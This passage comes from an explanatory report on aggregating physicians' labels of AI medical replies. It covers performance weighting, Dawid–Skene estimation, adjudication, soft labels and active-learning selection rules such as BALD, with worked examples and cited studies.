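| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.1 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Weighting made almost no difference among the three strong models on the easier test and added two points on the harder one. It helped more in the mixed panel, where equal averaging let weaker models lower the result. Even there, it did slightly worse on MMLU-Pro than the best model alone.

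The gains were largest in panels that included deliberately faulty experts. One panel combined three real models with five artificial ones that were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on the economics questions was 67% with equal weights and 89% with weights set separately for each subject.

Another panel had artificial specialists that were accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere. Giving each specialist a single weight across all subjects produced 89.4% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for equal weights and 94.2% for separate weights in each subject. If physicians also have uneven skills, a single weight per physician could make the pooled answers less accurate by giving a good cardiologist too much influence over skin conditions.

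But scoring by subject takes many more seeds. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, subject weights based on five seeds per subject scored 85.9%, slightly below the 86.5% for a single overall weight. With 50 seeds per subject, they scored 87.4%, slightly above the overall weight's 86.8%. Covering three specialties with 50 seeds each would take 150 judgments per physician, and the hospital's physicians had only 120 each.

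### What carries over to physicians' marks

Zheng and Zhang's experts were models rather than physicians, and some were artificial experts built to fail. None of these studies tests performance weights on clinicians' labels for training or grading AI. The closest evidence from human experts comes from the 49 studies, in which people estimated quantities. Much of the benefit there was a narrower range, which doesn't apply to yes-or-no marks.

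Good calibration may also be the wrong thing to reward in such marks. Cooke gives an example of two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days to which she gives a 5% chance, and so on. The second gives rain a chance below 50% on the 500 days when it stays dry and above 50% on the 500 days when it rains. Cooke considers the second forecaster wildly inaccurate and objects that she gets the better quadratic score. But the hospital would prefer someone like her if it wanted to know which replies were unsafe.

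Knowing each physician's skill perfectly might change few verdicts. Suppose three physicians judge a reply and are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely on good and bad replies. The best rule gives each physician's vote a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the physician's accuracy. The weights are 2.2, 1.4 and 1.4, so the two weaker physicians together outvote the strongest, and every verdict matches the simple majority's. Both methods are right 92.8% of the time.

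If the two weaker physicians were right only 70% of the time, letting the strongest overrule them would raise accuracy from 86.8% to 90%. But the hospital would first have to identify the strongest physician, and 15 seeds each would be too few to do that reliably. For ordinary marks, it would do better to count the physicians' votes equally. Performance weights are more promising when physicians estimate quantities, because a narrower range is useful there.

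## Combining judgments when no reference answer exists

For most AI replies, no biopsy or follow-up will show whether the reply was right. The hospital has only its physicians' marks, which often conflict. Seed questions can supply performance weights, but answering them uses up judgments. Several other methods use only the marks physicians make in their ordinary work.

### Votes and log-odds weights

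A majority vote works well when the voters are about equally good and make their mistakes independently. If three physicians each judge 80% of replies correctly and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% of replies and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. Weighting their votes would not improve this result, because the physicians are equally accurate.

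Weights matter when one physician is much better than the rest, as in the earlier panel with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. The log-odds weights follow from Bayes' rule. A physician with accuracy $p$ is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to pass a good reply as a bad one. If errors are independent, these ratios multiply across physicians and their logarithms add, so the panel should pass a reply when

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_m v_m \ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} > 0.$$

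Here $v_m$ is 1 if physician $m$ passes the reply and −1 if she fails it, and $\pi$ is the share of all replies that are good. If half are good, the first term is zero. The first physician's weight is 2.20 and her colleagues' are 0.85 each, so she decides every case. Her colleagues could overrule her only if each were right more than 75% of the time.

The two colleagues' judgments are still useful as a warning that the first physician may be wrong. When all three physicians agree, the verdict is right 98% of the time. On the 13% of replies where the first physician disagrees with both colleagues, she is right only 62% of the time, so those are the replies to review again.

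*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites research on visual perception in which groups did better than their best member when members had similar skill, but worse when their skills differed a lot. Studies of breast and skin cancer diagnosis found much the same.

The first term in the formula matters when most replies are good. With 77% good replies and three physicians who are each right 80% of the time, a reply that two of them fail and one passes has only a 54% chance of being bad. A simple majority vote would record it as bad without showing that uncertainty.

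### Estimating error rates from the marks alone

The formula requires each physician's accuracy, which nobody knows. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records without knowing any patient's true response. Their method alternates between estimating the true responses and estimating how often each person gets them wrong.

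Suppose physicians A, B and C all mark the same 200 replies, and a majority passes 100 of them. The table below covers those 100. The other 100 are a mirror image, with "pass" and "fail" swapped. The method has four steps:

1. Guess the answers. The first guess is the majority verdict on each reply.
2. Estimate each physician's error table, which shows how often she passes and fails good replies, and how often she passes and fails bad ones. If the guesses are right, A passed 87 of the 100 good replies and failed 13. B and C each passed 79 and failed 21.
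3. Re-estimate the answers from those tables. Where A failed a reply that B and C passed, the odds that it is good are $(0.13/0.87)\times(0.79/0.21)^2 = 2.1$, which is a probability of 68%.
4. Repeat. The next error tables count that reply as 68% of a good one and 32% of a bad one. The process continues until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, if $q_n(k)$ is the current probability that reply $n$ has true answer $k$, the share of such replies that physician $m$ marks as $j$ is

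$$A_m(j,k)=\frac{\sum_n q_n(k)\,\mathbf{1}\{m \text{ marks } n \text{ as } j\}}{\sum_n q_n(k)},$$

and the new probabilities are $q_n(k)\propto d(k)\prod_m A_m(j_{nm},k)$, where $d(k)$ is the overall share of answer $k$ and $j_{nm}$ is the mark that physician $m$ gave.

| A | B | C | Replies | Chance reply is good, round 1 | Round 7 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 45 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
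| Pass | Pass | Fail | 21 | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 21 | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 13 | 68% | 49% | 38% |

From the seventh round on, A's lone "fail" outweighs her colleagues' two passes. Dawid and Skene call their procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes several dozen rounds for the accuracy estimates to settle at 90% for A and 70% for B and C. The counts in the table are exactly what physicians with those accuracies would produce on average. The final verdicts are right on 180 of the 200 replies, compared with about 174 for the majority vote.

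This works without any known answers because the pattern of who agrees with whom carries information about accuracy. A agrees with each colleague on 66% of replies, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If their errors are independent, the natural explanation is that A is right more often. Real counts would be noisier, though. A disagreed with both colleagues on 26 replies and C did so on 42, but two equally good physicians could differ that much by chance about one time in 20.

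*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the method with majority voting on three sets of labels from online workers. On the first set, the method had an error rate of 30.0%, compared with 34.9% for majority voting. The rates were 12.0% and 21.3% on the second set, and 7.3% and 10.3% on the third. Online workers probably differ in skill far more than physicians do, and the second set had 39 workers for only 108 items, so a hospital with six physicians should expect a smaller gain.

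### Two raters, shared errors and a wrong majority

With only two physicians per reply, the marks don't contain enough information to work out how accurate each physician is. Suppose A and B agree on 66% of replies. Their accuracies could be 90% and 70%, in either order, or both could be 78%. When they disagree, the method has no basis for preferring either. Most HealthBench cases have this problem.

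If the pairs rotate, so that A and B judge some replies, B and C others, and A and C the rest, the three agreement rates are enough to estimate a single accuracy for each physician. Full error tables are harder to estimate from pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that do this, but a standard guarantee for these methods requires that, for each possible answer, some rater almost always recognises it. Having three raters judge each of a large number of cases is a safer basis for estimating the tables.

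Shared errors are more dangerous because the method counts them as evidence of skill. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and C trained with B and always gives the same answer as B. B and C agree on every reply, and A agrees with them on 66%. The method estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right 66% of the time. Its verdicts are right on 70% of replies, whereas A alone would be right on 90%.

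No formula can fix this from the marks alone, because two perfect physicians and a mediocre colleague would produce the same marks. The organiser needs outside information, and even a few reference answers would help. If B and C both got one seed question wrong, the organiser would know that they are not perfect.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

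$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy as a panel, but the actual panel reached 72%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

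*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models often share training data and methods, so physicians may be less alike than models are. Kohli calculated that human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. But physicians learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, and colleagues in one hospital also share local habits.

Newer methods try to model the dependence between raters. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that groups raters whose answers are correlated, then combines the groups. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the links between individual judges. *JABER* (2026) allows, as new judgments arrive, that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias. These ideas are sensible, but six physicians with 120 marks each would give such models very little data.

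The majority can also be wrong, as when five of the six physicians pass a reply with a serious omission. If each physician is right 80% of the time and half of all replies are good, the formula still gives this reply a 99.6% chance of being good. Dawid–Skene would also lower the estimated accuracy of the physician who objected, just as scoring against the majority view does.

Asking physicians how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had answered alone and took the more confident person's answer. This usually beat the better individual. It did worse on questions that most people got wrong, because people were more confident in the popular answer whether or not it was correct.

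### Choosing physicians by similarity

A simpler method skips the error tables and asks how often each physician agrees with the others. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show why this can work. If physician $i$ has accuracy $p_i$ and errors are independent, her expected agreement with a colleague of accuracy $p_j$ is

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

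The probability that a physician agrees with a colleague rises with the physician's accuracy, $p_i$, as long as the colleague is right more than half the time. Good physicians agree because they reach the same right answer, while poor ones make different mistakes.

The researchers tested the idea on cases with known outcomes. Among 101 radiologists who read 155 mammograms, each radiologist's average agreement with colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.56 with accuracy. Among 40 dermatologists who judged 108 skin lesions, the correlation was 0.83. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out groups with above-average accuracy.

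They used similarity to select people and didn't test it as a voting weight. An organiser could turn similarity scores into weights, but small differences between them would be unreliable. Suppose one physician in a panel of six is right 90% of the time and the other five are right 80% of the time. The better physician would agree with colleagues only about 5 percentage points more often than any of the others. If the panel judged 30 shared replies, the better physician would have a higher agreement rate than a given colleague roughly four times in five. Those replies would take 180 of the hospital's 720 judgments, but unlike most seed questions, they would also provide marks the hospital can use.

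Selecting physicians by similarity has the same weakness as Dawid–Skene when errors are shared. Suppose three of the six physicians come from one clinic, always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. The other three work independently and are right 80% of the time. On average, a clinic physician agrees with the other five 77% of the time, and an independent physician does so 64% of the time. Selecting by similarity would therefore keep the three less accurate physicians.

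Kurvers and colleagues found no sign of such cliques in their data, but similarity also failed to identify the people who got the hard cases right when most others were wrong. They point to an alternative from Prelec and others, in which people also predict how others will answer. This method favours the answer that is more popular than predicted. If the physicians expect 5% of colleagues to object to a missing warning and 30% do, the objection deserves a closer look.

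### Settling disagreements by discussion

In adjudication, specialists first judge each case alone and then discuss the cases on which they disagree. Unlike a vote, discussion can bring out a fact that only one physician noticed.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease and reach final grades through discussion. Before the discussions, the individual specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases finally graded as moderate or worse, while their majority vote caught 88.1%. When a separate panel of ophthalmologists voted, its most common error was missing a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, followed by mistaking dust or lens marks for disease.

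The study's design favours discussion in these figures, because the reference answer was the same specialists' final consensus. If a persuasive specialist talked two colleagues into a mistake, the study would count the original vote as wrong.

Pathology results allow a fairer test. *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used 100 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with confirmed lung cancer. Ten radiologists read them alone, and two small groups then met to agree on their answers. The researchers also fitted a latent class model from the same family as Dawid–Skene.

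| Method | Cancers caught | Normal X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class model, ten radiologists | 72.6% | 100% |
| Most experienced radiologist | 70.2% | 94.2% |
| Vote of seven | 68.8% | 100% |
| Discussion by two | 62.2% | 100% |
| Discussion by three | 60.4% | 98.2% |

Discussion came last, but the comparison is uneven. The model drew on ten people and the larger discussion on three, and there was only one discussion group of each size. Votes by three radiologists caught 65.3% of cancers on average, so the fairest comparison, three voting against three discussing, shows a gap of about five points, or two to three cancers out of 50. The study casts doubt on the common assumption that an adjudicated answer is close to the truth, but it doesn't show that discussion makes experts worse.

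Every expert-made standard also distorted the test of an AI system that looked for the cancers. The system's catch rate appeared 4 to 15 percentage points higher than it was, and the share of normal X-rays it cleared appeared 10 to 18 points lower. When the experts miss a cancer, the X-ray is labeled normal, so a correct detection by the system counts as a false alarm.

Whether discussion helps seems to depend on why people disagree. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists and measured how well the panels agreed with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

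| Finding | After a vote | If any one radiologist's "yes" counts | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some overlooked them, and those who had missed one usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture as present if any radiologist reported it worked as well as discussion and took no extra time. Discussion helped more with fluid in the lungs, where radiologists differed over how much was enough to report, though agreement stayed low. Discussion didn't help with nodules. The study measured whether two panels would reach the same answer, not whether that answer was correct.

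AI replies probably fall into similar categories. If one physician spots a dangerous drug interaction, the others can check it in a minute, so a single objection with a stated reason should be enough to reopen the case. If they differ over how cautious a reply should be, discussion is more useful for defining a threshold for caution than for settling that one reply.

Physicians can resolve disagreements without meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), specialists took turns reviewing disputed photographs online, and their grades closely matched those of a panel that met face to face. A rubric listing the features to look for reduced the number of rounds of review. In Duggan and colleagues' study, two rounds of online comments settled 88% of disagreements.

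Discussion still takes a large share of limited expert time. If pairs of physicians disagree on 22% of replies, as in HealthBench, panels of three will be split on about 33%. Suppose each split takes five minutes of all three physicians' time. The time the hospital has for 720 judgments would then cover 180 replies, with about 60 discussions, instead of 240 replies with a simple vote. The discussions are worth the time for a small test set that the hospital will use for years, but hard to justify for routine training labels.

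### When to keep the disagreement

All these methods assume that each reply has a correct verdict. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that this assumption treats every difference between people as error, when some differences are plausible and informative. If four of six physicians pass a reply, the hospital can record a soft label of 0.67 instead of a "pass" and train a model to predict that share. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Peterson and others in which image classifiers trained on soft labels did better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

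Six physicians give only a rough soft label. If four of them pass the reply and we had no prior view, the share of similar physicians who would pass it could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 87% (a 90% interval). A label can record that uncertainty as a distribution over the possible shares. It still doesn't show whether the two who failed the reply misread it or hold a different view, so the hospital should keep their reasons.

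Another approach is to train one network to read a reply and predict each of the six physicians' verdicts separately. For the psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a mental health reply must say that it comes from an AI, this would preserve two coherent positions that an average would blur, and the developer could see how many replies fail under each. With 120 marks per physician, the hospital has too few to train six models from scratch, but it could add a small adjustment for each physician to a shared model.

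A system in use, however, must either include a warning or leave it out. If the dispute is about facts, the hospital can base the decision on the probability of harm. If letting a bad reply through is five times as harmful as blocking a good one, the hospital should block any reply with more than a one-in-six chance of being bad. Suppose 77% of replies are good and three independent physicians are each right 80% of the time. A reply that only one of them fails has a 7% chance of being bad, so it goes through. If letting a bad reply through were 20 times as harmful as blocking a good one, the hospital should block that reply.

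This arithmetic doesn't work for a dispute about values, because the share of physicians who object isn't the probability that they are right. That share also depends on who is on the panel. Replacing one physician could turn a four-to-two split into three-to-three, and a system that learned from such labels might warn one patient and not the next for no good reason. Someone with the authority to take responsibility for the choice, such as the hospital's clinical governance committee, should set the rule after seeing the split and the reasons on each side. The physicians can then mark whether replies follow the rule, and the hospital can keep the original votes in case the committee reconsiders.

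## Selecting cases by uncertainty and model disagreement

Votes, weights and discussions only help with replies that physicians have already read. The hospital's physicians can read only a small share of its 20,000 replies. The simplest way to choose which ones they read is at random, but most of those replies may be obviously fine.

Most selection rules use a classifier, a model trained on the physicians' earlier marks to estimate the probability $p$ that each unread reply meets the clinical standard. The rule turns $p$ into a score, and the physicians judge the highest-scoring replies next.

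### Entropy, votes and BALD

Uncertainty sampling picks the replies about which the classifier is least sure. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.29 bits at 95% and zero at 100%. Another measure is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest answers. A small margin means a close call.

For a yes-or-no mark, both measures favour replies with a predicted probability near 50%, but they can disagree when there are three possible marks. Suppose a classifier gives one reply a 48% chance of being "safe", 47% of "needs editing" and 5% of "dangerous". The margin is one point and the entropy is 1.24 bits. For a second reply it gives 40%, 30% and 30%, so the margin is ten points and the entropy is 1.57 bits. The margin rule would pick the first reply, while the entropy rule would pick the second.

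Query by committee uses several classifiers trained on the same marks but with other differences, such as their random starting points. Each votes to pass or fail the reply. If $V$ of $C$ classifiers pass it, the vote entropy is $H(V/C)$. With four classifiers, a two-two split scores 1 bit, a three-one split scores 0.81 bits and a unanimous vote scores zero. Vote entropy doesn't measure how sure each classifier is, so two classifiers at 51% and two at 49% get the same score as two at 95% and two at 5%.

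Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule that keeps this information. They called it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For $M$ classifiers with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy:

$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

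The first term is the committee's total uncertainty, and the second is how unsure its members are individually. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from the members' disagreement.

The formula measures how much one more mark is expected to reveal about which classifier is right. Calculating this directly would require updating the classifiers for every candidate reply and every possible mark, which comes to 40,000 updates for the hospital's pool. Houlsby and colleagues showed how to calculate the same quantity from the current predictions alone.

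The table shows three replies and a committee of four, with all scores in bits.

| Case | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 (all wrong) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Case A is ambiguous. It might be the reply telling a patient who gave no medical history that ibuprofen is safe. One physician's mark would not be evidence for any of the four classifiers over the others. Uncertainty sampling would still be as likely to select Case A as Case B, because the average prediction is 50% in both.

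In case B, the committee lacks knowledge that a physician can supply. Two classifiers have learned that a certain drug combination is safe, and two have learned that it isn't. If a physician passes the reply, the first two become 19 times as credible as the others, and the committee's weighted prediction rises from 50% to about 91%.

In case C, all four classifiers make the same error, perhaps because they learned that an outdated dose is correct. The entropy is low and the BALD score is zero, so neither rule would choose this reply while less certain ones remained.

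A BALD score of zero doesn't prove that a reply like Case A is ambiguous. Four classifiers trained without any questions about a rare disease may all predict 50% for a reply about it, and a physician's mark could then improve them a lot. The score is only useful if the classifiers' predictions differ where they have little relevant training data.

### Building a committee from language models

The committee that takes the least compute to train is a set of small networks on top of one language model. Melikidze and colleagues built theirs this way and kept the language model fixed, so only the small networks needed training. But if the language model's representation of a reply leaves out a detail such as the patient's kidney function, no member of the committee can use it.

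An organiser can also put the same question to one model several times. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes scoring the answers by their average similarity in meaning. If the answers differ, the model is probably uncertain. Repeated sampling misses confident errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets a high similarity score.

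Models from different companies can catch some of these errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared five models of similar size. For each question they calculated

$$\text{disagreement} = S_{\text{within}} - S_{\text{between}},$$

where $S_{\text{within}}$ is the average similarity among one model's own answers and $S_{\text{between}}$ is their average similarity to the other models' answers. A model whose answers are 0.95 similar to each other but only 0.60 similar to everyone else's scores 0.35.

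Even among the 5% of answers on which the models were most self-consistent, wrong answers showed more disagreement between models than right ones did. Two answers from each of five models also identified errors better than ten answers from one model, so the improvement didn't come from collecting more text. On a set of short factual questions, the AUC for spotting errors rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

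Hamidieh and colleagues recommend using a committee of plausible competing models that are not near-copies of each other, and giving more weight to the more credible ones. Their measure worked worst on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summaries, because two good answers could look like a disagreement. Replies to patients have the same problem, but the hospital can largely avoid it by asking each model whether an existing reply meets the standard instead of having each write its own.

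Models sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to medicine. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in 24 models' errors that would suggest missing knowledge. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly because of one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letters. An organiser can run the same check by swapping the order of "pass" and "fail" and ignoring any disagreement that disappears.

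### Errors that the whole committee shares

Using different companies' models makes Case C less common, but not rare. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a weak committee member with a stronger one may therefore leave fewer disagreements to learn from.

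These percentages don't carry over directly to pass-or-fail marks, because when there is only one wrong answer, two models that are both wrong always agree. The important number for the hospital is how often the whole committee is wrong at once. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 9% of the items on which they were unanimous.

A larger committee helps if the organiser takes lone dissenters into account. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so at least one model dissented on about nine in ten of the majority's errors. Ranking questions by vote entropy can miss these errors, because a 14-to-1 split scores only 0.35 bits and goes to the back of the queue. The organiser can't just move such splits to the front either,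 because weak models also dissent on easy questions.

There are more careful ways to choose models for a committee than picking them from different companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their texts compress together. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program needs less space to store their texts together than separately. They measured this on answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair of models made the same errors on ten unrelated tests.

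Shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). The compression test needs few resources and no physician time, so it seems worth running before choosing a committee. Even the least similar models shared more errors than expected by chance, so any committee will miss some replies like Case C.

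### Close pairs or large gaps

Uncertainty sampling picks the preference pairs with the smallest estimated reward gap, where the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability closest to 50%. BALD also works for preference pairs, since Houlsby and colleagues treat each pair as a single yes-or-no case. BALD gives a score of zero to a pair if every model predicts 50%.

Other rules come from experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. Suppose a list of numbers $z$ describes how two answers differ, for instance in length and caution, and the reward gap is $z^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the unknown weight of each feature. If $p$ is the probability that a physician prefers the first answer, one judgment adds

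$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

to a matrix that records how much the judgments reveal about $\theta$. A D-optimal design picks pairs that shrink the overall range of plausible weights as much as possible. A G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any one pair.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both designs consider only how wide the uncertainty is. If a reward gap lies somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5, its size is very uncertain, but there is little doubt about which answer is better. They would instead ask about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty,

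$$\text{RU} = w-|\hat g|,$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated gap and $w$ is the margin of error on either side. The result is positive only if the range includes zero, which means that either answer could be the better one.

Melikidze and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the pair of answers with the largest plausible gap in reward. A related rule, DRTS, randomly samples a reward for each answer from its plausible range, then pairs an answer that comes out highest with one that comes out lowest.

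Suppose an AI system has written a good, a fair and a poor answer to the same question. Their estimated rewards are 2, 1.5 and −1, with margins of error of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| Pair | Plausible gap | Highest plausible chance that the first answer wins | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and fair | −0.5 to 1.5 | 82% | 0.5 |
| Good and poor | 1.5 to 4.5 | 99% | −1.5 |
| Fair and poor | 1 to 4 | 98% | −1 |

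Zhao and Jun's rule picks the good and fair answers, the only pair whose order is in doubt. DeltaUCB picks the good and poor answers. A rule based on width alone would pick either of the two pairs that include the poor answer.

Zhao and Jun support their rule with a mathematical example in which 99 of 100 unrelated kinds of pair have a gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their rule needs about 200 judgments to get every kind right, while a width-based rule needs about 10,000 because it keeps selecting pairs that it has already settled.

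Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap gives a clearer training signal. Rules designed to find the best answer often paired two strong answers, which left the model little to learn from. In their experiments, pairs with large gaps produced much better fine-tuned models than uncertain pairs did, but only slightly better reward models.

The conflict arises partly because the judgments serve different purposes. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, including the close ones. Melikidze and colleagues got their largest improvements from a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. That method seems to benefit from pairs where one answer is clearly better.

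Large-gap pairs are also a poor use of a physician's time. If the estimated gap is 3, the formula already predicts the physician's choice with 95% confidence. An automated judge, like the one Melikidze and colleagues used throughout their experiments, could label these pairs, leaving physicians to judge those whose order is uncertain. The hospital might also struggle to find large gaps, because a single system's answers are often similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues drew their answers from 30 models of very different sizes.

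Close pairs can take many judgments to settle. Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is exactly tied, but physicians sometimes split evenly. If they prefer one answer 55% to 45%, it would take almost 400 judgments of that pair to establish the majority view with the usual confidence. An organiser who uses Zhao and Jun's rule should limit how often it selects the same pair or very similar ones.

### Choosing a batch and getting started

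In theory, a classifier should learn from each mark before choosing the next reply, but physicians work in sessions, so the hospital has to prepare perhaps 60 replies at a time. If it picks the 60 highest-scoring replies, 20 of them may be about the same drug.

BALD can measure this waste. Suppose the batch includes two near-identical replies, both like Case B. Each scores 0.71 bits alone, but together they provide only 0.88 bits because the first mark already provides most of the information in the second. If the first and third classifiers had instead disagreed with the second and fourth on the second reply, the two marks would provide the full 1.43 bits.

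BatchBALD (Kirsch et al., 2019), cited in *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021), accounts for this overlap by scoring a batch as a whole. Other methods ignore uncertainty and spread the selection across the pool. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes core-set methods that try to cover every region of the data.

One of the methods Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) test in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* is a simple compromise. It shortlists the 50 most uncertain cases, then repeatedly picks the one that differs most from those already in the batch until the batch has ten. The hospital could do the same with a shortlist of 300 replies for a batch of 60. This needs only a measure of similarity between texts, which standard software provides.

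The first batch is harder to choose because the classifier has nothing to learn from yet. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD sometimes chose badly at the start and suggested picking the first few cases at random. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm begins with a G-optimal design, which needs no earlier marks. A language model can also provide rough first predictions if the organiser gives it the clinical standard, though its confident errors will influence which replies the physicians see.

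Starting with a random batch is a slow way to find rare problems. Lewis and Gale warned in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* that without a good initial classifier, it may take a long time to find any examples of a rare category. If 100 of the hospital's 20,000 replies are dangerous, a random batch of 60 has only a 26% chance of including one or more. The organiser can add known dangerous replies to the first batch, or correct replies with errors deliberately inserted.

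### Hard cases and odd cases

Replies that are hard for a classifier are often hard for physicians too. Gruber and colleagues point out that active learning usually assumes one true label per case, a labeller who never makes mistakes and the same cost for every label. These assumptions are less likely to hold under uncertainty sampling, because it selects the replies that physicians are most likely to misjudge or disagree about, and these replies probably take longer to read. If the average time per judgment rises from five minutes to eight, the hospital's 60 hours cover 450 judgments instead of 720.

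Houlsby and colleagues tested this weakness on artificial data with a block of random labels where the two categories meet. Entropy sampling and hard-vote committees both did poorly because they kept selecting cases the models could learn nothing from. BALD did better because it distinguishes noisy cases from ones the models haven't yet learned. Entropy did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that those data contained little noise.

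Physicians' marks contain a lot of noise, which should favour BALD at the hospital. But BALD can discount noisy replies only if the classifiers have learned which replies are noisy. That is difficult with a few hundred marks, especially if most replies have been marked only once.

Gruber and colleagues describe a remedy in which a separate model is trained to predict how much people will disagree. The organiser then picks the cases where this prediction differs most from the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier is at 50% but physicians will probably agree, their marks should be informative, whereas if physicians will probably split too, 50% may be the right answer. However, disagreement is hard to predict, and Borgohain and Mariathas did only slightly better than chance for AI replies.

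For now, the hospital would do better to start its check for missing context with the highest-scoring replies, since incomplete questions are likely to be common near 50%. Physicians should also be able to mark a reply as impossible to judge, so they don't have to guess.

Unusual replies cause a different problem. A classifier may be very unsure about a reply to a message that mixes two languages or includes a pasted insurance form. A physician's mark on it would say little about the other 19,999 replies. One remedy is to multiply each score by how typical the reply is:

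$$\text{score}(x)\times\left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\text{sim}(x,x_u)\right)^{\beta}$$

The bracket contains the average similarity between reply $x$ and all $U$ replies in the pool, and $\beta$ sets how much typicality matters. With $\beta=1$, an odd reply with a score of 0.7 and an average similarity of 0.1 gets a final score of 0.07. A common medication question with a score of 0.4 and an average similarity of 0.4 gets 0.16, so it goes first.

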